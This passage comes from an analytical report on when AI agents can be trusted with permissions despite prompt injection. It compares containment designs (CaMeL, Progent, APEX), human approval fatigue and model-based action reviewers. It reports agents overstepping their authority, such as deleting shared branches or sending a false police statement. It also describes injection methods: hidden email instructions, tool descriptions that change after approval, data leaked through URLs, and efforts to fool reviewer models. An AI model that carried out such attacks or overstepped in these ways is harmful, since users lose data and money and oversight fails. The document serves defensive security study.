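The same formula, turned around, gives the highest success rate at which a permission is still worth granting. If *B* is the yearly benefit of the permission, the break-even rate is:

*s* = *B* ÷ (*N* × *a* × *L*)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the user values the mail agent at $500 a year and the payment agent at $200. The mail agent then breaks even at an attack success rate of 1%, and the payment agent at about 13%. Opus 5, at 0.2%, is good enough for both. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 3.1%, is good enough for the payment agent but not for the mail agent. An agent can be ready for one permission and not for another, so calling it "ready" means little without naming the permission.

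A hospital deciding whether to let an agent email patient records needs the attack success rate over repeated attempts, not the single-attempt rate, because an attacker who wants those records will keep trying. Suppose one such attacker makes 15 attempts a year, a leak costs $2 million, and the agent saves the hospital $20,000 a year. The hospital breaks even if the attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding within those 15 attempts. The rate for Opus 5 was 2.0%. Safeguards might bring it below 1%, but the hospital would also want a margin for attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

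Current tests are too small to prove that an agent meets a limit like this. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that attackers can break fewer than 1% of scenarios takes about 300 scenarios without a failure. The edition of Gray Swan's benchmark in the Opus 5 card has 28 scenarios, so even a perfect score would only show that the rate is below about 10%. Showing that the payment agent's rate is below 13% takes only about 22 scenarios without a failure, and testers already run tests that large.

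Neither company has published a threshold. Anthropic came closest in November 2025, when it said that a 1% success rate in the browser was still a meaningful risk. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* explains that the 1% came from tests with an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques. Anthropic didn't consider 1% low enough to call the problem solved, but it didn't say what rate would be. The prompt injection sections of the cards for Opus 5 and Astra compare each model with earlier ones but set no rate that a model must reach before it gets a permission.

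Both companies publish thresholds for other dangers. Anthropic's policy describes how much help with chemical or biological weapons would require stronger protections, and OpenAI's does the same for cyberattacks. A threshold for prompt injection would be harder to keep up to date, because the tests become too easy as models improve. Anthropic has retired an older Gray Swan benchmark on which its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and Wallace and colleagues found that the commonly used tests had also become too easy for OpenAI's latest models. Every new model would soon pass a threshold based on an old test. A more durable rule would specify the permission, the number of attempts and the attacker's preparation. For access to a mailbox, it might require that testers who have practised on the current version succeed in no more than 1% of new scenarios within 15 attempts.

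## Limits enforced outside the model

Even if a company can't be sure how often attackers will hijack its agent, it can limit what a hijacked agent can do. With system-level containment, ordinary software around the model enforces these limits, so they hold even when the model obeys an attacker. For example, an agent without permission to send email can't forward anyone's tax documents, however often attacks on the model succeed.

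The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) distinguishes deterministic controls from probabilistic ones. The Forum is an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded. Deterministic controls, such as blocked network connections, treat the same request the same way every time, while probabilistic controls, such as probes, are sometimes wrong. The brief advises developers not to rely on detection alone and to put some limits where nothing the model reads can override them.

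### Least privilege and sandboxes

The simplest kind of containment is least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. A user who wants a summary of her unread email can connect the agent with a credential that allows only reading. If a stranger's message causes the agent to try to send out her tax documents, the mail server rejects the request, but the message can still make the summary misleading.

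An agent that answers email needs wider permissions. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that such an agent could process only messages from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. Each limit makes it harder for a stranger to steal mail through the agent but rules out some useful work. A sales agent that reads only messages from trusted senders, for example, would miss enquiries from new customers.

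A sandbox is a closed environment for running the agent's code, and software outside it controls which files and network addresses the code can reach. A coding agent's sandbox might hold a copy of one project and allow connections only to the site that supplies its software libraries. If an injected instruction told the agent to upload the developer's passwords, the agent would find no passwords and couldn't contact the attacker's server. It could still put a back door in the project, because it needs to be able to edit the project. Data can also leak through an approved site that forwards requests elsewhere, as a Microsoft Teams service did in the EchoLeak attack.

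Software could also grant each permission when a step in a task needs it and revoke it straight afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as an open research question. The approach suits a one-off task better than a recurring one, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every morning, because the agent needs the same permissions every day for the recurring task.

The timing of the revocation matters, as Dongol (2026) showed in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, using proofs that a computer checked. Dongol compares an agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted content. Let *D* be the set of pairs of private values that an attacker can tell apart from what an agent sends out. The agent is "relatively secure" if:

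*D*(agent) ⊆ *D*(twin)

An agent passes if an attacker can learn nothing through injections that he couldn't have learned from the twin. Suppose an assistant sends the user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that triggers this reply gains the attacker nothing, because an honest request would have got the same reply. But if the assistant also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it include the code in its reply, the assistant fails, because the twin would never send the code.

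Dongol proved that an agent meets this standard if software permanently revokes every tool an injection could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted content. Revoking the tools after the agent has read a stranger's email is too late, even if it has not yet opened a private file, because its memory may already contain private data.

The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call, and it covers leaks but not other damage, such as deleted files. It also requires the agent to settle its plan before reading anything untrusted, so it doesn't cover agents that choose each step after reading the result of the last one, as general-purpose browser agents do. An agent can also meet the standard while being useless, because software that refused every call would pass. An agent that has lost its send tool can't reply to the email it has just read, even if that is its task.

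### Separating reading from acting

An agent that replies to email must be able to act after reading a message without the message determining the action. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes the dual-model pattern that Willison proposed for this in April 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, ordinary software stores the summary under a label such as "$email-summary-1". The privileged model can use that label to tell the software to display the summary, without seeing the text.

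*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, including Willison's. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Trigger a listed action, if he writes the request himself |
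| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted content | Change the text of an email that the plan sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get a file wrongly counted as an invoice |
| Dual model | A quarantined model reads, and a privileged model acts | Change a value that the quarantined model extracts |
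| Code-then-execute | The privileged model writes a whole program in advance, and software runs it | Change the text of an email that the program sends |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's prompt before the model sees the results of a query | Influence the query, which the model writes before the deletion |

These patterns work by making the agent unable to do arbitrary tasks. For a coding agent that needs documentation from strangers, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model convert the documentation into a list of commands, with each name limited to 30 characters. The coding agent then doesn't see any of the explanations or examples. Even this may let an attack through, according to Willison (2025), because an attacker could fit the name "run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance" within the limit. The name alludes to a well-known command for deleting files.

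### One task through CaMeL

Willison missed a weakness in the dual-model pattern. The privileged model's plan can be safe even when an attacker supplies the values that go into it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) presents CaMeL, which keeps the two models and adds data-flow tracking, a record of where every value came from.

Suppose a user asks her agent to "send the document Bob asked for to the address in his last email". With a program adapted from one of Willison's examples, CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

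1. The privileged model receives the request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
email = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address to use", email)
title = ask_quarantined_model("Find the document Bob wants", email)
document = get_file(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program. It fetches Bob's email and tags it as untrusted.
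3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts the answer only if it has the form of an email address, and tags it as derived from the email.
4. The quarantined model returns the title of the document, which gets the same tag.
5. The interpreter fetches the file. Tags can also record who is allowed to read it.
6. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. A simple policy allows the message if the user already trusts the address, and otherwise asks her to approve it.

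Suppose that Bob's email quotes a message from a stranger, with hidden instructions to delete the user's backups. The backups won't be deleted, because the program has no line that deletes anything and the email can't add one. The privileged model never reads the instructions, and the quarantined model has no tools, so the most it can do is return a strange address or title.

The stranger could instead make the quarantined model return his own address. Under the dual-model pattern, the document would go to him, because the plan is to send it to whatever address that model returns. In CaMeL, the tag shows that the address came from an email. The interpreter checks it against the addresses the user trusts, finds no match, and pauses for her approval.

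The document's title is harder to protect. If the hidden text makes the quarantined model return "2025 tax return" instead of "price list", and leaves Bob's usual address unchanged, the program runs as written and sends Bob the tax return. That is a serious leak if the attacker is Bob or has broken into his account. A stricter policy could require that Bob already has permission to read the file, which would protect the tax return. But Bob could still receive the wrong one of two files he is allowed to see, and someone would have to keep those permissions up to date.

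CaMeL also cannot distinguish a fraudulent address from Bob's new one, because the tag records only where the address came from. The user therefore has to decide in both cases.

### The cost in completed tasks

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) reports CaMeL's own results from 2025. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo test bed, while an agent with no defence completed 84%. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. None of the attacks it was meant to stop succeeded. These did not include attacks that only change text, for instance to make a summary misleading.

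CaMeL's designers also found side channels, which are ways to leak data that the tags miss. For example, if a program contacts a website once for each unread message, the site's owner learns how many messages there are, even though no message leaves the system. The tags also depend on data being labeled correctly at the start. Narisetty and colleagues note that these systems trust everything in the user's request, including text the user pasted from a stranger's web page.

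Someone also has to write the policies. Willison praises CaMeL as the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't just add more AI, but he is nervous about users writing security policies. He has worked in application security for two decades and still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system for managing permissions.

Newer systems have a language model write the rules. In Progent, from 2025, these rules set which tool calls a task may make, and ordinary software enforces them. Developers can add Progent to an existing agent without rebuilding it, which they can't do with CaMeL. The Progent paper reports that the system cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. But the model can also loosen the rules after seeing what the tools return, so an attacker could try to use that content to get more permissions.

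In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tried to get the rule-writing model to allow harmful actions, using injections that presented each action as a routine step somebody had already approved. They ran the test three times on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and office tasks. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, served as both the agent and the rule-writer.

Without a defence, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases on average. Progent reduced this to 4.2%, and the new attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases against it. These averages include office tasks on which no attack worked even without Progent. On the Slack tasks alone, Progent cut the standard attack's success rate from 58.3% to 10.8%.

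The researchers suspect the milder wording of their injections also made the agent less likely to obey them, so the low rate may be due as much to weak attacks as to the defence. They tried only one handwritten style of attack on eight user tasks per setting, and never tried to do harm using only the actions the rules already allowed. The work is not peer-reviewed, and their company, LaunchSafe, builds its own security tools on this kind of defence. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is much weaker than that from the tests that broke many filters and trained defences.

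In this test, Progent also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent made about 15 times as many calls to a model. Much of the drop in completed tasks probably came from having such a small model write the rules, because the drop was far smaller in a later test with a stronger model.

### APEX

The later test comes from *APEX* (2026), an October paper from Tsinghua University and eight other institutions. Its defence, also called APEX, has a model turn the user's request into a contract before the agent reads anything untrusted. The contract lists the actions the agent may take and where each detail of those actions may come from. Nothing can change the contract afterwards, so an injection can't widen it, though one might widen Progent's rules.

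In one example, a user asks her agent to read a notice from her landlord and adjust her rent payment. The notice announces a €100 increase, and an attacker has added an instruction to pay a different account. Under the contract, the agent may take only the size of the increase from the notice and must take the account number from the existing payment. When the agent proposes paying the attacker's account, APEX rejects the payment, restores the old account number and completes the task. But the amount still comes from the notice, so an attacker who changed €100 to €1,000 would probably succeed.

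APEX also plants decoys. In another example, a user wants a login program, and the coding guide her agent consults contains a hidden instruction to add an administrator with a known password. Before the agent sees the guide, APEX replaces that username and password with random strings. If the strings appear in the program the agent writes, APEX blocks the file because the agent has copied something the user never asked for.

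The researchers ran APEX and competing systems on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows results for AgentDojo and for part of Agent Security Bench (ASB), which adds tools that serve the attacker and plants text telling the agent to use them.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack (of 97) | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | ASB attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
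| None | 86 | 17.0% | 59.8% |
| CaMeL | 74 | 1.1% | 13.8% |
| Progent | 85 | 0.6% | 14.3% |
| APEX | 84 | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL thus reduced the number of completed tasks by twelve, and APEX by only two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CaMeL, because the test treated every request for the user's approval as a refusal. CaMeL also has no ready-made policy for ASB, so the researchers generated one, and CaMeL's 13.8% may reflect that policy more than its own design.

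APEX stopped every attack on five of six benchmarks and all but one of 180 on the sixth. It also stopped every attack in five further tests in which an automated attacker revised its text to get past the defence. But these attackers had at most ten drafts for each attack, compared with 200 attempts in Anthropic's tests. The smallest of the five tests had 44 cases, so by the rule of three the true attack success rate there could be as high as 7%.

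The one attack that succeeded was an instruction to favour the United States in an economic report. The user had asked for a report, and the one the agent wrote contained no forbidden value, so neither of APEX's checks detected the attack. APEX also blocked a legitimate step in 218 of 5,486 attack cases.

APEX largely avoids CaMeL's drawbacks by relying on a model's judgement, but this makes its guarantee weaker. Its security proof assumes that the contract matches what the user meant, and that a model chooses correctly when several values fit. Replacing the model that runs the defence with GLM-5.2 raised the attack success rate on the sixth benchmark from 0.6% to 2.8%. The rate is still low, but APEX's limits are only partly outside the model because their effectiveness depends on which model interprets them.

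### Controlling the path from source to action

A developer who can't specify a whole task in advance can still guard the few points where harm would occur. OpenAI does this in ChatGPT, using an idea from security engineering called source-sink analysis. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For an agent, a web page could be the source, and following a link could be the sink.

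Most of the attacks OpenAI sees try to make ChatGPT send secrets from a conversation to a third party. OpenAI says most of them fail because its training makes the model refuse. For the rest, OpenAI has a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation in what the agent is about to transmit. If it finds any, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. Apps that the agent builds inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox, which asks for the user's consent if an app tries to communicate unexpectedly.

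The Frontier Model Forum describes a related check that stops an agent from automatically opening any web address that isn't already in a public index. An address with a line of the user's email added to the end won't be in the index, so the check can block it without judging whether the page that suggested it was malicious. An attacker might get around this by publishing 26 ordinary pages, one for each letter, and having the agent open them in an order that spells out a password. This would be slow and conspicuous, but it shows why a rule that checks each request separately may miss a leak spread over many requests.

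Checks like these don't restrict how the agent plans, so they reduce task completion far less than CaMeL does. But they protect only the sinks the developer has thought of. A check on outgoing data won't stop a hijacked agent from deleting files or buying the wrong product.

### Containment compared with robustness

A developer who wants to give an agent a permission can point to a robust model, to containment around it, or to both.

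| | Model-level robustness | System-level containment |
|---|---|---|
| What it assures | The model rarely obeys injected instructions | Certain actions can't happen, whatever the model does |
| Against whom | Attackers similar to those in training and tests | Any attacker who can only write untrusted content, provided the software and policy are correct |
| For which tasks | Any task, including open-ended ones | Tasks whose permitted actions someone can state in advance |
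| How it fails | A new kind of attack works, perhaps on every agent that runs the same model | The policy allows something harmful, a side channel leaks data, or users loosen limits that block too much |

Willison argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks is useless, because attackers will look for the other 1%. This argument is convincing for an agent with access to a hospital's patient records, but much less convincing for one that books restaurant tables.

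The hospital can use containment instead of requiring the agent to pass a 300-scenario test without a single failure. Suppose a doctor selects a patient, and ordinary software takes the record and the email address from that patient's file. The agent only writes the covering note, from a template, and can't choose the recipient or the attachment. An injection could then spoil the note, but it couldn't send the record to a stranger, even if the model followed every injected instruction.

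Limits enforced outside the model are the best argument for giving agents access before models are robust. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that careful design may keep an agent secure even if attackers can hijack its model. If they are right, requiring a robust model before granting access is too strict, because the system as a whole can resist injection. Companies already rely on such limits to some extent. For instance, Atlas's logged-out mode protects the user's accounts without making the model harder to fool.

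A common objection to such limits is that people want agents for work that nobody can specify in advance. Suppose a user asks a browser agent to find a flat and write to the landlords who seem reliable. She doesn't know which websites it will visit, which forms it will fill in or whom it will write to. A policy that lets the agent send her details through any form would let it send them to a fraudster, but one that allows only known recipients would stop it from contacting any landlord. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this problem and think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they run on the current kind of language model.

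The problem also affects much smaller tasks. An agent that adds meetings to a calendar when people request them by email has to let those emails trigger actions. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for this family of defences. The *APEX* paper acknowledges that its contracts can't fully express a request like "execute the TODOs in this email".

A user may describe a task without stating all her limits. In *AGENTANTIBODY*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to handle requests for a report. An outsider asks for a copy, and the agent sends one. This fits the task and uses the expected tool, but the user would have wanted to confirm before internal material left the company. A policy derived only from her request wouldn't require that confirmation.

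Weng and colleagues' defence learns such rules from the user's corrections. When it started with no rules, an average of 35.0% of the first five attacks succeeded, but only 6.1% of the first 80 did, or about five in all. That would be a good record for an agent that shares routine reports but a poor one for an agent with access to a bank account, because the user has to suffer some losses before the defence learns to prevent them. The defence also uses a language model to recognise attacks, so it can't offer the kind of guarantee that makes containment attractive.

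The reply refutes the idea that containment could make a general-purpose agent safe with every permission at once. It is a weaker argument against granting permissions one at a time, because an open-ended task often has only a few dangerous steps. The agent looking for a flat can browse freely without the user's logins, and software can block its access to her bank account and other mail. But it still has to send her name and phone number to strangers, and no fixed rule can tell an honest landlord from a fraudster. For that step, she has to rely on the model's own resistance to being fooled, or the agent has to ask for her approval.

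## Human approval and why it wears out

The user looking for a flat can have her agent show her a confirmation prompt, a request for approval, before it writes to a landlord. Suppose hidden text on a listings site makes the agent try to send a scan of her passport to a fraudster. If the prompt reads "Send message to landlord?", she will approve it, because she wants to write to landlords. To catch the attack, she has to see the actual message, address and attached file before the agent sends anything, and she has to know that landlords don't need a passport scan before a viewing.

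Ordinary software should write the approval prompt from the tool call itself. If the model writes the description, an attacker who has hijacked it can make it describe a passport scan as a "rental enquiry form". Software should also decide when to ask, because a hijacked model that is only trained to ask may skip the question, while a mail program that holds every outgoing message until the user approves it will hold the attacker's message too.

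### How products ask

OpenAI's consumer agents rely partly on the model to ask the user for confirmation. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked before 91.0% of the actions that required it, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. It asked before every financial transaction and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI presents these figures as evidence about the agent's own mistakes, so they are a poor guide to how often a hijacked agent would ask.

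When the agent uses its visual browser in a sensitive place, such as a logged-in bank or email account, watch mode requires the user to supervise for the rest of the task, whether or not the model decides to ask. The software pauses the agent if she becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. This ensures that she is present, but not that she is reading. Operator, the earlier browsing agent, also had a takeover mode, in which the user typed passwords and card details herself and OpenAI took no screenshots of what she entered.

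Asking for approval protects the user only if the agent doesn't proceed without an answer. According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an independent summary of the product, the agent can in some cases go ahead when the user doesn't respond.

Newer OpenAI models receive written instructions about when to ask for approval, called a confirmation policy. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. It cut the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs that ended in an unintended outcome from 18.8% to 8.0%, and the share with unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate of unintended outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and the rate of data leaks didn't fall. Asking evidently helps a model with poor judgement much more than one that already avoids most of these mistakes.

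Coding agents ask far more often. By default, Claude Code has traditionally asked before changing files or running most commands. In Codex, the user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

### Evidence that people stop reading

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from approving many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from roughly 93% in an earlier count. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because nearly everything a coding agent asks to do is harmless, and a user who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. This may be because they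 read plans more closely, or because plans are more often bad.

Users' settings are better evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned the approval prompts off at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Many users had also written rules that let any Python program run without approval, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files or upload them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found such rules among its own staff, including one that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks off.

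The most direct evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers guarding their own files might do better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Part of the decline over a session may also come from who reaches 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Even so, the testers caught few dangerous commands at the start, before they had much reason to be tired.

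Research from before these agents existed found similar inattention. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues watched people install phone apps and found that 17% paid attention to the permissions each app requested. In a separate survey, only 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed appearance held attention better.

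People do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates, but fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. Much of the difference may be because certificate warnings were often false alarms. Design matters too, since Firefox users clicked through only a third of their certificate warnings.

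Supervision looked more effective in an experiment reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025). Participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent, Operator, on web pages built to trick people into choices they didn't want. They approved the agent's actions by letting the playback continue and objected by skipping. Oversight helped people avoid more of the tricks, but it also narrowed their attention and took mental effort. However, they supervised only eight tasks, which is much less tiring than supervising an agent every working day.

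### One malicious prompt in 10,000

Suppose a user sees 50 approval prompts a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. She sees a malicious one about every 200 days. If she catches 90% of them, an attack gets past her about once every five and a half years. If her attention falls and she catches only 10%, an attack gets past her about every seven months.

She has almost no way to notice this decline, because careful reading and careless clicking have the same result on 199 days out of 200. Her employer would notice sooner, because a company with 1,000 such users faces five malicious prompts a day. One gets through every two days if users read 90% of prompts carefully, and nine if they read only 10% carefully.

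Careful reading is also expensive. At five seconds a prompt, she spends nearly 14 hours reading for each malicious prompt she meets. If her time is worth $50 an hour, stopping one attack costs about $770, not counting interruptions to her work. That is worth paying to protect a company's source code, but not to protect a folder she could restore from a backup.

Removing harmless prompts reduces the time a user spends reading for each malicious one. Anthropic says that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. With the same cut, the user in the example would see eight prompts a day. If an attack still had to cross the sandbox's limits, she would see malicious prompts as often as before, but they would make up one in 1,600 prompts, and she would spend just over two hours reading for each one.

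### When an attentive user approves the attack

Approval can fail even if the user reads every word, because what she approved may change afterwards. *MCP Security Notification*, published by the security company Invariant Labs in April 2025, describes how this can happen to people who connect tools through MCP. The user adds a server, reads the tool descriptions it supplies, finds nothing wrong and approves the tools. The model uses those descriptions as guidance on how to use the tools. Later the server's owner rewrites a description to include instructions for the model. If the user's program doesn't require new approval, her earlier approval still applies, even though she hasn't seen the new description.

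Invariant Labs demonstrated this with an agent that was also connected to WhatsApp. The malicious server first offered a harmless tool that supplied a fact of the day. On a later launch, it switched to a description that made the agent send the user's message history to the attacker's number. In another demonstration, a tool for adding two numbers took the user's private key as an extra input, and the approval window in Cursor, a coding program, didn't show the full input.

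Software can prevent the switch by storing a fingerprint of each tool's description and asking for approval again whenever the description changes, as Invariant Labs recommended. This wouldn't stop a publisher who changes a tool's code but not its description, as the publisher of postmark-mcp did after fifteen clean versions.

A broad approval creates a similar gap. A developer who lets Codex run a type of command for the whole session may have checked the first command closely, but the approval also covers later ones shaped by an injection. Some approval prompts also describe the action accurately but leave out what the developer needs to judge it. "Run build.py" names the file the agent will run but doesn't show the code inside, which could be harmful.

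The user may also have no more information than the agent. If the forged meeting request comes from the supplier's hacked account, the approval prompt shows her a reply to the supplier's real address, and she will probably approve it.

### Models that review the agent's actions

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model that answers most of these prompts in the user's place. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps.

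Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how auto mode decides which actions to allow. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review, since a developer can inspect and undo the edits. For anything riskier, a fast filter allows or blocks the action, with a bias towards blocking. If it blocks, the model behind the filter reviews the action again, reasoning step by step. If the model still refuses, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

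OpenAI's Auto-review applies only when Codex tries to act outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer refused seven, and Codex found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted somebody. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* says that users must still approve Codex's use of other apps on their computer themselves.

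Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' output or the agent's explanations. This makes it hard to mislead, but it sometimes lacks context. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer does see tool output and the agent's visible messages, so it could check the ID, but an attacker's text can reach it.

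The table gives the error rates that the companies published when they introduced these systems.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions refused | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Attacks or data leaks missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 0.7% of synthetic injections in three categories; 9.8% across all categories |

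In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorised, such as by deleting shared branches of a project when asked to tidy up. The two columns come from different tests, so they can't show which reviewer is better. Anthropic's 17% is nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI says most of the cases its reviewer missed across all categories were not serious, and that its researchers often agreed with the decision to allow them.

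In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. OpenAI found a similar weakness when it adapted Auto-review for dots. The reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised.

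Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a safety company, to attack auto mode, and strengthened it against the attacks that worked. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

The rarity of attacks is a problem for these reviewers too. If one action in 10,000 is malicious, a reviewer that wrongly refuses 0.4% of harmless actions raises about 40 false alarms for each real attack. A user who had to handle them all would soon ignore them. Auto mode and Auto-review avoid this by sending the refusal to the agent, which can usually find another way with little extra work.

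### Did the companies remove a working check?

There are serious arguments against handing approval to a model. A person can know things that never appear in the session, such as that the finance team is in the middle of an audit. Different people also make different mistakes, whereas an attack that fools the reviewer model may work on every customer who uses it. Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code often succeeded with auto mode on. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and don't expect such a system ever to offer guarantees. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every prompt.

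The case for the change is that few people were reading carefully. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped six that it had allowed. In the 50-prompt example, a reviewer that misses 11% of attacks would let one through about once in five years, which is close to the user's own rate at 90% attention.

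In the same data, a tired person added little to the reviewer. The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands, but only six, or about 5%, of the 116 that auto mode missed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, perhaps based on the work they were doing, and a model graded the harm.

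For routine coding prompts, then, human approval had mostly stopped working as a check before the companies replaced it. But nearly all the evidence comes from the companies that sell the replacement, and they benefit when agents run longer without stopping. The evidence also concerns prompts that people see dozens of times a day, so it doesn't show that a user would approve a rare request to empty her savings account without scrutinizing it.

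### Where approval is still worth its cost

Approval works best for actions that are rare, hard to undo and easy to understand. Users keep reading the prompts when they are rare. If an action is easy to undo, an undo button takes less effort than a prompt and works even if nobody was paying attention when the agent acted.

A bank transfer to a new recipient is a good candidate for human approval. Most people make few of them, they are hard to reverse, and an approval prompt can show the name, account and amount in one line. The user also knows better than any model whom she owes money. A shell command is usually a poor candidate, since it may be one of 50 that day and its effects may depend on files the prompt doesn't show. There are exceptions, such as high-stakes changes to the systems a company runs on, where Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves.

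Developers can make more actions easy to understand by combining small steps into one decision. A person can't judge 40 database commands one at a time, but she may well notice that a plan involves deleting last year's customer records. The software would then have to hold the agent to that plan, or an injection could change the steps after she approves it.

Approval also suits the flat-hunter's messages fairly well, because she sends perhaps a dozen, can't unsend them, and can read each one on a single screen. If the approval prompt lists the attachment, she will probably stop the passport scan from being sent. But if the whole listing is a fraud, the prompt will show a polite enquiry to someone who looks like a landlord, and she is likely to approve it.

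## Why resisting injection is not enough to justify access

Resistance to injection helps only when a harmful action is caused by text an attacker wrote, while an approval prompt can stop the action whatever caused it. An agent that ignored every injected instruction could still send a false statement to the police, and in July 2026 one of Anthropic's agents sent one with no attacker involved.

Under the precondition claim, nobody should give an agent access until it resists prompt injection. This makes resistance necessary for access, which is too strict where containment provides enough protection instead. The claim doesn't make resistance sufficient to justify access, but people can easily read it that way, because "not until it resists injection" suggests that access should follow once it does.

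The earlier formula for expected yearly loss includes only losses from attacks. A fuller version adds the harm an agent does by overstepping, which here means acting without its principals' authorisation when no attacker told it to. The agent may misread the request, exceed its authority, or pursue the right goal by forbidden means.

expected yearly loss = (*N* × *a* × *s* × *L*) + (*M* × *e* × *K*)

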